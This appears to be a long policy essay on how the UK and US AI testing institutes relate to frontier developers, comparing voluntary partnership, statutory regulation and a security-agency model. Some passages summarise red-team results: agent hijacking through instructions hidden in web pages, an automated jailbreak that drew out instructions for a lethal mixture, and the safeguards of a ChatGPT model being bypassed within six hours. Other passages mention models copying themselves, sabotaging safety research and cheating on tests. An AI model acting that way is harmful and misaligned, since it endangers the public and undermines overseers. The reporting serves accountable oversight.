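This enthusiasm is weak evidence, because almost any company would rather have an adviser than an inspector. The access companies have given, including to models with their safeguards reduced or removed, is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether they would give a regulator less.

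### Speed, and companies in other countries

Narayan also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the way AI is developing. The Online Safety Act is a good example. Parliament passed it in October 2023, about a week before the government launched the institute. Ofcom's codes on illegal content did not come into force until March 2025, according to DSIT. By then the institute had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Less than a year later, ministers were asking for new powers because of the Act's gap over chatbots.

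The abilities that testers look for also change quickly. The AI Security Institute reported that success rates in tests of whether models could copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Legislators who had written a threshold for self-copying into law in 2023 might have needed to revise it within two years. An institute and a developer can agree on new tests between one model and the next.

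However, Parliament could give the institute a general right of access and let its staff choose the tests. The argument about speed would then be much weaker, because it is an objection to detailed statutes.

The argument about foreign companies is harder to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but American-owned. Britain can punish foreign firms for what they offer to people in Britain. Under the Online Safety Act, for example, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue. An order to hand over an unreleased model held on servers abroad would be much harder to enforce.

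A developer that disliked a British testing law could also release its models in Britain late, or not at all. British users would lose the product, while criminals abroad could still use it to attack British hospitals. If the institute asks for voluntary access instead, it may get to see models that are outside the jurisdiction of British courts.

This reasoning does not apply to the US centre, because the US government has plenty of legal authority over companies based in the country. It also assumes that the companies are free to cooperate, but the White House's intervention in September 2026 showed that Washington can affect what British testers see.

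### Hiring people who could work for the developers

Supporters of partnership think that a research body can attract experts despite the pay cut by offering interesting problems and access to unreleased models. They doubt that an inspectorate could do the same.

The AI Security Institute recruits on this basis, comparing itself to a start-up inside government and advertising its access to models, priority use of public supercomputers and long-term funding. DSIT's research budget for the four years from 2026–27 includes £240 million for the institute, or about £60 million a year. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board.

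The pitch seems to work. The institute's technical staff come from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, though that description does not show how many came from frontier developers. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that he was "instantly struck" by the team's talent when he joined as director. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is an American who was 25 when The Star published *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A traditional inspectorate would probably not have given him that job.

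A research body can hire these people, but a regulator may be able to as well. If it had a legal right of access, it could promise recruits work on unreleased models with more certainty than the institute can. The greater risk is probably that researchers would lose research time to preparing evidence for appeals and answering company lawyers, and some would leave.

The US centre is also a partner without powers, but it has a small budget and has had trouble keeping a director. Money and stable management may matter to recruits at least as much as a lack of powers.

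### From finding to fix

Ministers mainly cite results. Narayan told MPs in April 2026 that the institute's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". In March he had said, without giving a figure, that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed "a large number" of vulnerabilities before release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 for their figure of "dozens" of vulnerabilities, but DSIT gave no number in that report's review of the institute's year. The figure is plausible for a body that has tested more than 30 models, but it is best treated as an estimate.

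Beaumont's review of 2025 includes a much larger figure, 62,000. The figure comes from an exercise with Grey Swan, an AI security company, and is not a count of flaws found before release.

The best-documented fix followed an American test of OpenAI's systems. The centre's staff combined traditional software vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. The testers used OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

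They reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This is close to the ideal case for partnership, because nobody had to serve a formal notice or argue about whether OpenAI had broken a rule. The account is OpenAI's own, but a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out the success rate.

In the best-described British case, the attack is clearer than the repair. In a test described by The Star, a model at first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture at home. Davies's team then used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtained hacking tips in about six hours.

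Davies and his colleagues share the problems they find. The public mostly has general statements about what happens next. The UK government (2025) wrote that the institute was "already helping companies identify and fix vulnerabilities" before wide use, and Narayan named OpenAI and Anthropic in the March answer as companies that had made such fixes. These statements support the claim that developers act on the findings but do not show how OpenAI responded to the six-hour attack.

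Testing models from several companies also gives the institute knowledge that no single developer has. The AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but the expert effort this took differed forty-fold between two models released six months apart. Better safeguards can make an attack much harder, even if they don't make it impossible. An institute that has attacked both models can tell the developer with weaker safeguards how far behind it is.

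### Ignored findings and flaws the companies would have found

A list of fixed flaws gives little information about the unfixed ones. If an institute reports 40 flaws and the developer fixes 36, a minister can truthfully announce 36 fixes. The other four may have needed weeks of retraining, and they may also be the most dangerous.

The British government does not publish enough for outsiders to rule this out. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the government won't confirm which models the institute has seen, outsiders are unlikely to learn which warnings a developer rejected.

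Describing an unfixed flaw could help attackers, which is a good reason to keep the flaw secret but not to withhold totals. Some months after each release, the institute could publish how many flaws it reported, how serious they were and how many the developer fixed. A voluntary agreement could provide for this without a new law. A developer might refuse, but its refusal would be informative.

It is also hard to know whether the developers would have found the flaws themselves. They pay their own staff to attack their models, and might have found some of the same flaws a week later. Measuring the institutes' contribution properly would require comparing each of their reports with a list of the flaws the developer knew about before the test, which only the developer has.

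OpenAI fixed the hijacking flaw in one business day, so it probably would have fixed it sooner had it known about it. Government testers are also more likely to contribute something where the relevant knowledge is secret, as with chemical weapons. And it is worth finding a flaw before a criminal does, even if the company would have found it eventually.

But OpenAI's repair also took little effort, and a developer has its own reasons to spend a day closing a hole that could embarrass it. Delaying a flagship model for two months because an adviser is worried would be a much bigger concession. The UK government says that the institute's work "helps companies make risk-aware deployment decisions", which could include a delay. Narayan told MPs about changes to models but gave no example of a company postponing a release.

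## The case for supervision backed by law

A developer can release a model on schedule even after a government institute has found a serious flaw in it and explained the flaw clearly. People who want legal powers for testers mostly accept that voluntary testing has led to fixes for real flaws. They worry about cases where the institute and the developer disagree, because the decision then rests with the developer, which expects to profit from the release.

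### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Leading developers have written policies describing which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards such a model would need. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, many of them promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

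A developer can also rewrite its own commitments. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, but OpenAI would do that check itself.

Companies set their own thresholds because governments had none, and a company's policy is better than no policy. But the policies leave a lot to judgement. Honest experts can disagree about whether a model gives "significant" help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon, and the company has to decide just before a launch on which it may have spent billions.

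The company also doesn't bear most of the risk. If someone used its model to help start an epidemic, most of the victims would not be its customers, and no court could make the company pay for all the harm. Economists would expect a company in this position to take more risk than the public would choose, even if all its employees are conscientious.

The institutes don't certify models as safe, so no public body decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking. More testing would not settle that decision. Rough writes that experts still disagree about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Someone has to decide despite that uncertainty, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that such decisions must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

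This is a strong argument about who should decide, but a weaker one that they would decide well. A regulator gets far more blame for allowing a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, an old complaint about the approval of medicines. A minister might also hold back a model because of a bad headline, or let one through because the developer was about to announce a data centre. But MPs could make the minister explain the decision.

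### From the 2024 critique to the lapsed bill

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, called for the UK's new AI safety institute to become part of a wider regulatory system with the power to require access to models and block unsafe ones. It argued in *Safety first?* that laboratory tests reveal little about whether a model is safe in a particular job, that companies could limit what the safety institute's testers saw, and that the testers could not act on what they found.

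The point about particular jobs resembles the ministers' own argument for regulating AI where people use it. But a hospital regulator who wants to know why a diagnostic tool fails may need information about the underlying model that only the developer has. Regulators who oversee AI at the point of use may therefore need the power to require developers to provide such information.

In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern at suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access for pre-release testing, according to WiredGov. The committee reasoned that if nobody can follow how a model reaches its answers, testers have to examine those answers much more thoroughly. It cautiously recommended that the next government be ready to legislate if it found gaps in regulators' powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be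 prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*.

The next government planned to legislate. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary in July 2024, had said that Labour would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. Ministers drew up a short bill on the most powerful models, and *The Guardian* reported in June 2025 that it would have required companies to hand over their models to the UK institute for testing. The institute would then have had a legal right to test the models instead of relying on companies to invite it.

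Ministers delayed the bill because, according to *The Guardian*, they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They later discussed a broader bill that would also cover copyright, but have introduced neither. The episode suggests that good drafting alone is not enough to secure legal powers. The government had a large majority, a manifesto promise and a narrow bill, and it still backed off before Parliament had voted on it.

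Criticism grew in 2026. On 4 June, a peer told the House of Lords that the Ada Lovelace Institute considered the government's approach "chronically insufficient" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described British law on AI as patchy and confused, with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026).

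The Joint Committee on Human Rights also answered the argument about the point of use. It found that large developers can too freely pass legal liability to the organisations that use their models. A council or a small employer has fewer resources than the developer and is badly placed to spot a fault inside the model. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. The company that trained a model is nearly always best able to prevent harm from its dangerous abilities.

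### What the business committee found

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. Seven of its eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as the work of their opponents. The committee called the UK institute's work "invaluable" and listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, three of which directly concern testers and developers.

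One problem is that the institute has no statutory power to obtain a model. The committee listed this second, after the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm. That order makes sense because an official who could inspect a model but had no agreed standard for judging it could only report an opinion, as the institute does now.

The committee also found that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. A developer publishes a system card, and readers have to trust its choice of tests and its account of the results. Outside evaluators help, but often only as far as the company allows. At a hearing with the prime minister on 30 November, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Anthropic may have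 had good security or commercial reasons, but under a voluntary arrangement nobody outside the company can rule on whether they were good enough.

Blaise Metreweli, who heads the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), also supports independent checks, and said on 5 December that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Metreweli wants independent evaluation to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. Metreweli also compared the UK institute's funding, given as £80 million a year, with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is at least 25,000 times as much. With that difference in resources, it is unrealistic to expect the institute to find everything without the developers' evidence.

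The last of the three gaps is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The power to restrict matters because a regulator that could only ban models would rarely dare to do so. With the power to restrict, it could instead require a developer to limit a model's most dangerous functions to vetted users, or to release the model in stages.

Two more gaps the committee identified show why a right to test models just before release might not be enough. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months, and the committee wants stronger controls on this and on training. In a letter to the prime minister dated 29 November, the UK institute warned that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could outpace human oversight. A model doing that work could cause trouble before anyone has set a release date. The committee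 also wants stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, because an order to withdraw a model achieves very little once its developer has published the weights.

The committee acknowledged that an act of Parliament would not solve all these problems, since firms in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. It suggested combining targeted laws with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It asked the government to explain how these measures would fit together.

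### One disputed release

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model on 1 March. On 1 February it sends the UK institute a snapshot with reduced safeguards. The institute's biologists find that the model can coach beginners through a step in growing a dangerous virus that they usually get wrong. Testers then try the version with full safeguards and get the same advice in an afternoon.

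The developer's staff have run a similar study. They think the advice adds little to what a determined person could find in textbooks and videos, and that a beginner would fail at later steps anyway. The company's policy requires extra safeguards only for models that provide "significant" help, and its safety committee decides that this one doesn't. Both positions are reasonable, and nobody can ethically run the experiment that would settle the matter.

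Under today's arrangements, the institute sends its findings to the developer and the two teams hold some tense calls. The developer blocks the prompts that the testers used and offers to monitor the rest. The institute thinks its testers could find a new attack in another afternoon. It can warn ministers, and a minister can call the chief executive, but no one in the British government can order a delay.

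The model comes out on 1 March. In the system card, the developer writes that the UK institute tested the model and that the company addressed its findings. This is true in a way, but a weakness remains. The institute can't easily reply in public, because describing the weakness might help an attacker and might breach the terms of its access, and it still needs that access for the next model.

Suppose Parliament filled the gaps that the business committee identified. The details would depend on the legislation, but the main steps are fairly clear. The government would already have defined the kinds of biological help it considers unacceptable, so the decision would no longer depend on what the company means by "significant". The developer would have to supply the final version of the model, not just an early snapshot, along with its evidence that the safeguards work.

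This time the same disagreement goes to a regulator. The institute gives its assessment, and the developer argues that the risk is small. The regulator might accept the developer's argument, and the model would come out on 1 March as before. It might allow the release but restrict the biology functions to vetted laboratories until the developer has built a better filter. Or it might delay the whole release until April. The developer could presumably appeal, and MPs could question the minister about the decision either way.

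Even with the extra law, the regulator is still guessing about the beginner's chances, just as the developer was, and it may guess wrong and keep a useful research tool from hospitals for six weeks. But the developer now has to convince a public body that the model is safe enough, whereas today the institute has to convince the developer that it is dangerous, so poor evidence becomes mainly the developer's problem.

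The case for legal powers is strongest when the disputed harm would be huge and irreversible, because waiting would then do much less damage than a mistake. It is weaker for harms such as poor medical advice, which a developer can correct after release. A law that treated both the same way would cause a lot of delay without adding much safety.

### One body or two

Parliament could give the powers to the UK institute itself. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants strict limits on advanced AI, proposes this in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The institute would become an independent statutory regulator that licenses developers, sets safety standards and enforces them. An AI Security Board, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group, would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model.

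ControlAI wants three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplication). The developer would have to submit plans for reducing the risks and shutting the model down. Data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence if their machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. Businesses that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the product did not make the model significantly more capable.

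The compute threshold of 10¹⁷ operations a second looks much too low. A data centre running at that speed would need just over three years to reach the training threshold, even at perfect efficiency. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard choice for AI training in 2023, can reach that speed. The regulator would therefore have to license university clusters and mid-sized companies that could not plausibly build a frontier model. It might justify this as a way to stop developers from pooling many small sites, but a body with a little over 100 technical staff could spend most of its time on paperwork.

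ControlAI would also ban whole classes of AI systems, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and any that improve other AI systems. The second ban would prohibit work that frontier developers do every day. The institute would stop being a research partner and start enforcing a ban on much of that research. But someone could reject these bans and still want the institute to have a right of access and the power to delay releases.

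The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points towards the other design, in which the institute advises and a separate regulator decides. It wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and talent that the institute's work has relied on, and it wants the government to make the decisions about risk, informed by the institute's expertise.

Having a single body both test and regulate models has big practical advantages. Very few people understand both frontier models and a field such as virology, and the institute has already hired some of them. A new regulator would have to compete with the institute for these people or rely on the institute's judgment. If it relied on that judgment, the institute would in effect make the decision, and the regulator's formal approval would only add a few weeks. With one body, the people who ran the tests could explain them to the people making the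 decision the same afternoon.

Two separate bodies might also each leave the hard decisions to the other. After a disaster, the institute could tell MPs that it only measures abilities, and the regulator could tell them that it only follows expert advice.

On the other side, a power to license developers would be hard to combine with two relationships the institute already has with them. It does joint research with Google DeepMind, and it helps companies repair their safeguards. If its staff helped design a safeguard and then had to decide whether it was good enough, they would be judging work that was partly their own. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute in October as already treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew, even though it had no powers.

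Separating the adviser from the regulator can also make disagreement visible. If the adviser publicly says a model is too dangerous and the regulator allows it anyway, journalists and MPs can ask why. Within a single organisation, a sceptical biologist may be overruled in a meeting without outsiders hearing about it.

The most popular argument for keeping the institute separate from the regulator is that developers would keep talking freely to a body that cannot punish them. But if the institute must give the regulator all its findings, a sensible company lawyer will treat the two as one body. The argument therefore only works if the institute may keep some findings to itself, and the regulator could then approve a model without knowing about a flaw that public employees had already found.

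Parliament could manage this by having the institute pass on the results of required tests in full, but letting it keep findings from voluntary research confidential unless it discovered an immediate danger. The two sides would argue over where the boundary lay, but they would know the rules before they spoke. Without a rule like this, a second body would protect candour less than its supporters hope.

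### The French nuclear merger

France used the two-body design in nuclear power for more than twenty years before giving it up. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) licensed and inspected nuclear plants. The Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), which was over three times as large, did research and gave ASN technical assessments. In February 2023 the government announced that it would merge them.

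Ministers wanted reviews and decisions to go more smoothly because France was preparing to build new reactors and extend the lives of old ones. In July 2023 a report by the parliamentary office for science and technology supported a merger. Jean-Luc Fugit and Stéphane Piednoir, who wrote the report, expected a single authority to pool scarce skills and have more influence. These arguments are similar to those for giving powers to the UK institute.

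IRSN's unions and many of its scientists opposed the plan, as did the national association of the local committees that inform people living near nuclear sites. They feared that experts who worked for the decision-maker would come under pressure to fit its timetable, and that the public would no longer see an independent assessment alongside the official decision. They also thought it reckless to reorganise nuclear safety just as the workload was about to grow. The National Assembly rejected the merger in March 2023.

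The government then introduced a separate bill, which Parliament approved in April 2024 and which became law in May. The combined body, the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), began work on 1 January 2025. As a concession to the critics, the law requires ASNR to distinguish between the staff who carry out an expert assessment and those who prepare the decision, which keeps some of the old separation.

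This useful but limited precedent suggests that a country can run two bodies for a long time, but that the delay and duplication may eventually annoy a government that wants to build things quickly. British ministers who want rapid AI adoption could easily become impatient too. The precedent also suggests that the number of organisations matters less than whether the experts can put an unwelcome view on record before the decision. ControlAI's split between a board and an advisory group could allow this if the group could publish its advice.

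However, France did not have to choose between relying on operators' consent and compelling them. ASN already had legal powers over the operators, who could not move a power station abroad or refuse to let inspectors look at it. The merger therefore provides no evidence about whether AI developers would be less candid with an institute that had legal powers. ASNR has also existed for less than two years, which is far too short to judge its effect on very rare accidents.

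### International principles first

Andy Burnham's government agrees with the critics about much of the problem but wants to start with international action. Byrne records that on 30 November Burnham set out four principles to MPs: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Independent experts would check whether developers were managing the risks effectively, and might work inside the companies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham wants countries to unite urgently behind the principle that humans must always retain control.

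Burnham told MPs that people at leading developers, including Anthropic, had privately supported this kind of intervention because they too worried about the speed of progress. This weakens the idea that companies will resist any supervision. But a company risks little by supporting a principle in private, and many might support verification while hoping to choose the verifiers.

Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Until then, the government does not want its own testing law. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to require independent testing of advanced models. Business Quarter reports that Reynolds thought a British law could do little to restrain technology that American and Chinese companies control, and might cut Britain off from the tools it needs to defend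 itself.

Reynolds is right that Britain cannot slow AI development in California by passing an act in Westminster. But a law that lets testers examine a model before British hospitals and banks start using it could be worth having even if it had no effect on the pace of research. Britain would not be acting alone, since the European Union already has binding rules for general-purpose models.

The two ministers' positions are in some tension, since Burnham wants independent experts to verify developers' claims and Reynolds opposes a British law that would require it. They could both be right if an international agreement came first and national laws followed. But the agreement alone would not give a British tester the right to see anything. Parliament would still have to create that right, so waiting for the agreement only delays drafting the law.

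The government has kept the option of introducing protections before the talks finish, but it is unclear what would lead it to do so. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. International negotiation is a respectable reason to wait, and it also allows an undecided cabinet to postpone a decision.

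While the government waits, the institute will keep testing models only when developers invite it to. It will probably also have to advise ministers on how an international verification system should work, and developers with firm views about that system will decide whether the institute can examine their models.

### Three American proposals

The United States has direct authority over the companies that matter most, so an American law could change the relationship much more than a British one. By early December 2026, three proposals were before Congress or in circulation, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

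- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give government evaluators a regulator that could act on a bad result. It would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know that the government could stop a model without knowing exactly what the model had to pass.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This comes closest to the way medicines regulators work.
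- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could watch a model develop and would not have to wait for the company to send a snapshot, though most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI approach deals best with models that companies use internally before release. It resembles the American system for nuclear power, in which federal inspectors work full-time at each plant. Evaluators would have daily contact with the people they check, so they would need some protection against coming to act as colleagues rather than supervisors.

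All three proposals put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses the US centre. This could make it easy for the centre's testers to advise the regulator, much as the British committee has in mind. It would also leave much power with the president, who appoints and can dismiss the commerce secretary. A president could press the regulator to approve a friendly company's model or delay a critic's.

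The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants a separate AI Regulatory Commission, partly to reduce this kind of pressure. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) suggests that it have five members and a chair, so that no single official decides alone, and that it report on AI's dangers within 90 days of being created. The commission might also have to consult the defence secretary and the secretary of state in some cases.

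But Sunstein doubts that Congress can still make such a commission independent, because the Supreme Court has recently rejected most limits on the president's power to remove the heads of agencies. As a fallback, Sunstein suggests that the president publicly promise not to dismiss members without good cause. No court could enforce that promise, so the commission's independence would depend on the president choosing to keep it, even though Congress would have created the commission to end reliance on voluntary commitments from companies.

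## The case for a security agency, and the renamings since 2025

While legislators in both countries argued about new regulators, ministers gave the existing institutes new names and some new priorities. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US body dropped "safety" from its name that June and took its present name in the autumn of 2026. The British change in particular fits the view that dangerous AI is a national security problem, like espionage or the spread of chemical weapons, and that its testers should work alongside the agencies that handle those threats.

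### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after an AI summit in Paris. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that businesses will only use AI if they trust it, so the government had to reduce the risks before the country could enjoy the benefits. He described criminals who had used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call and steal $25 million. The institute's own results were also worrying, because in 2024 models had performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time.

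Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the institute's remit in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would study chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also keep studying whether a model could become dangerous without anyone misusing it. In Munich, Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* said the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI", but it was wrong about the risks.

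The institute did drop bias and freedom of speech. Kyle told Onwurah that the department was handling them elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. In Munich he gave a more political reason, saying that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and that it was not for them to decide what counts as discrimination.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament in a written statement that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This was mostly true, but the government had dropped a plan from the 2023 founding paper to examine whether models treat groups unfairly.

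It also added some work. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on subjects including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had published the weights.

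The government did not mean any of this to alarm developers. Kyle told the audience in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access", and the same press release announced the government's memorandum with Anthropic on AI in public services. A separate government unit had arranged that deal, not the institute, but Kyle would probably have chosen another day to announce it if he had wanted to distance the institute from the companies.

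### The American body becomes a centre for innovation

The US institute was in a weak position when President Trump returned to office. Fortune (2025) reported in February that its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure and that NIST, its parent agency, had no permanent head either. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a plan to change the name but keep largely the same responsibilities. A few days later, on 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name that dropped the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

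In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence, he promised the centre would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language somewhat contradictory. The complaint about regulation was also odd because the institute had never regulated anyone.

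The rest of the statement was friendlier to industry than anything in Kyle's letter. It gave the centre its present role as industry's main point of contact in government. The centre would also help companies write voluntary standards, assess how America was doing in the international competition over AI, and work towards American "dominance" of international standards. Lutnick kept the testing but told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Unlike Kyle, he did not mention AI escaping human control. An official could read "demonstrable" as excluding that danger, or as including anything that testers can produce in a laboratory.

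Observers at the time expected little practical change. FedScoop wrote that the centre's main role looked more or less the same. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the core mission had survived because politicians of both parties, industry and the public supported it.

### "Super Intelligence"

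The centre's most recent renaming stemmed almost entirely from a government-wide change in terminology. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord with developers, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" across the federal government. Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

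Officials at least act as if they take the new term seriously. On 13 November, a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country, and a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be the cause. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Hendrix (2026) conceded in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

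NIST kept the six duties that Lutnick announced for the centre in June 2025 almost word for word, replacing "AI" with "SI". The new name is misleading, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and the centre also tests ordinary commercial models.

Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress ever attached a duty to the term, that definition could determine which models the duty covered.

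### What the researchers went on doing

The institutes' research changed less than their names. Much of the American security work began under the US institute's old name, so Lutnick inherited a body that was already testing for security risks. Before the first renaming, the institute had set up the TRAINS Taskforce, with experts from the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and others. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

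The centre has also worked on subjects other than weapons and hacking, and a laboratory worried only about foreign hackers would not need most of that work. NIST lists work from the CAISI period on the statistics of AI evaluation and on monitoring models after release. The centre has also studied how AI agents cheat on tests. Under the CAISSI name, it has published advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they could find elsewhere. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027.

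The clearest change is the attention to China. Before the renaming, the institute's best-known reports were about American models, which it tested with the UK institute. Since then, CAISI has published assessments of DeepSeek's models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3. In its AI Action Plan, the administration also told the centre to check Chinese models, but not American ones, for censorship and Communist Party talking points. British ministers had just decided that a security institute should not work on freedom of speech.

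In Britain, the criminal misuse team was new. But the AI Security Institute has since published its study of whether models would sabotage safety research, and it agreed with Google DeepMind to study AI's social and emotional effects. Neither fits a narrow idea of security. Its stated mission of giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" would have suited the old name just as well.

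### Secret knowledge and political survival

When DSIT founded the UK institute, it cited the need for state secrets in some tests. That need is also a good argument for a security agency. Suppose a model gives someone correct instructions for most of a chemical weapon but gets one late step wrong. A university chemist might call the answer harmless, but a government specialist may know that a real terrorist group got stuck at an earlier step, which the model explains correctly. Similarly, an intelligence agency that has watched a foreign group break into power companies can judge whether a model's hacking plan would work outside a test.

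This was Kyle's reason for having the institute work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

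But an institute can use classified knowledge without becoming a security agency. The TRAINS Taskforce did this under a civilian body with "safety" in its name, and under Lutnick's list the centre was to lead only *unclassified* evaluations. The argument supports close working links and security clearances much more strongly than it supports putting a security agency in charge.

Supporters can also point out that governments of any party want protection from weapons and cyber-attacks, so a security mandate should outlast elections. Experience in both countries fits this. Conservatives founded the UK institute, and Labour has kept it under two prime ministers. A Democratic president created the US body, and a Republican administration kept it despite disliking most of its predecessor's AI policy.

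Trump's own change of course is stronger evidence. On the first day of his new term, he set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It changed course because a new group of models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, were extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. An appeal to fairness or consumer protection would probably not have moved this administration so far.

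However, the new name may have contributed little to the US centre's survival. Until shortly before the June 2025 announcement, the administration had planned to keep "safety" in the name, and the duties would have been much the same. It is also easier to preserve an office than its influence, and the centre lost most of its say over important decisions after surviving the change of government.

### Pressure on companies

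Frontier developers depend heavily on governments, including for contracts and permission to sell abroad. A body close to the security departments could use this dependence to get models and changes that a research institute can only request.

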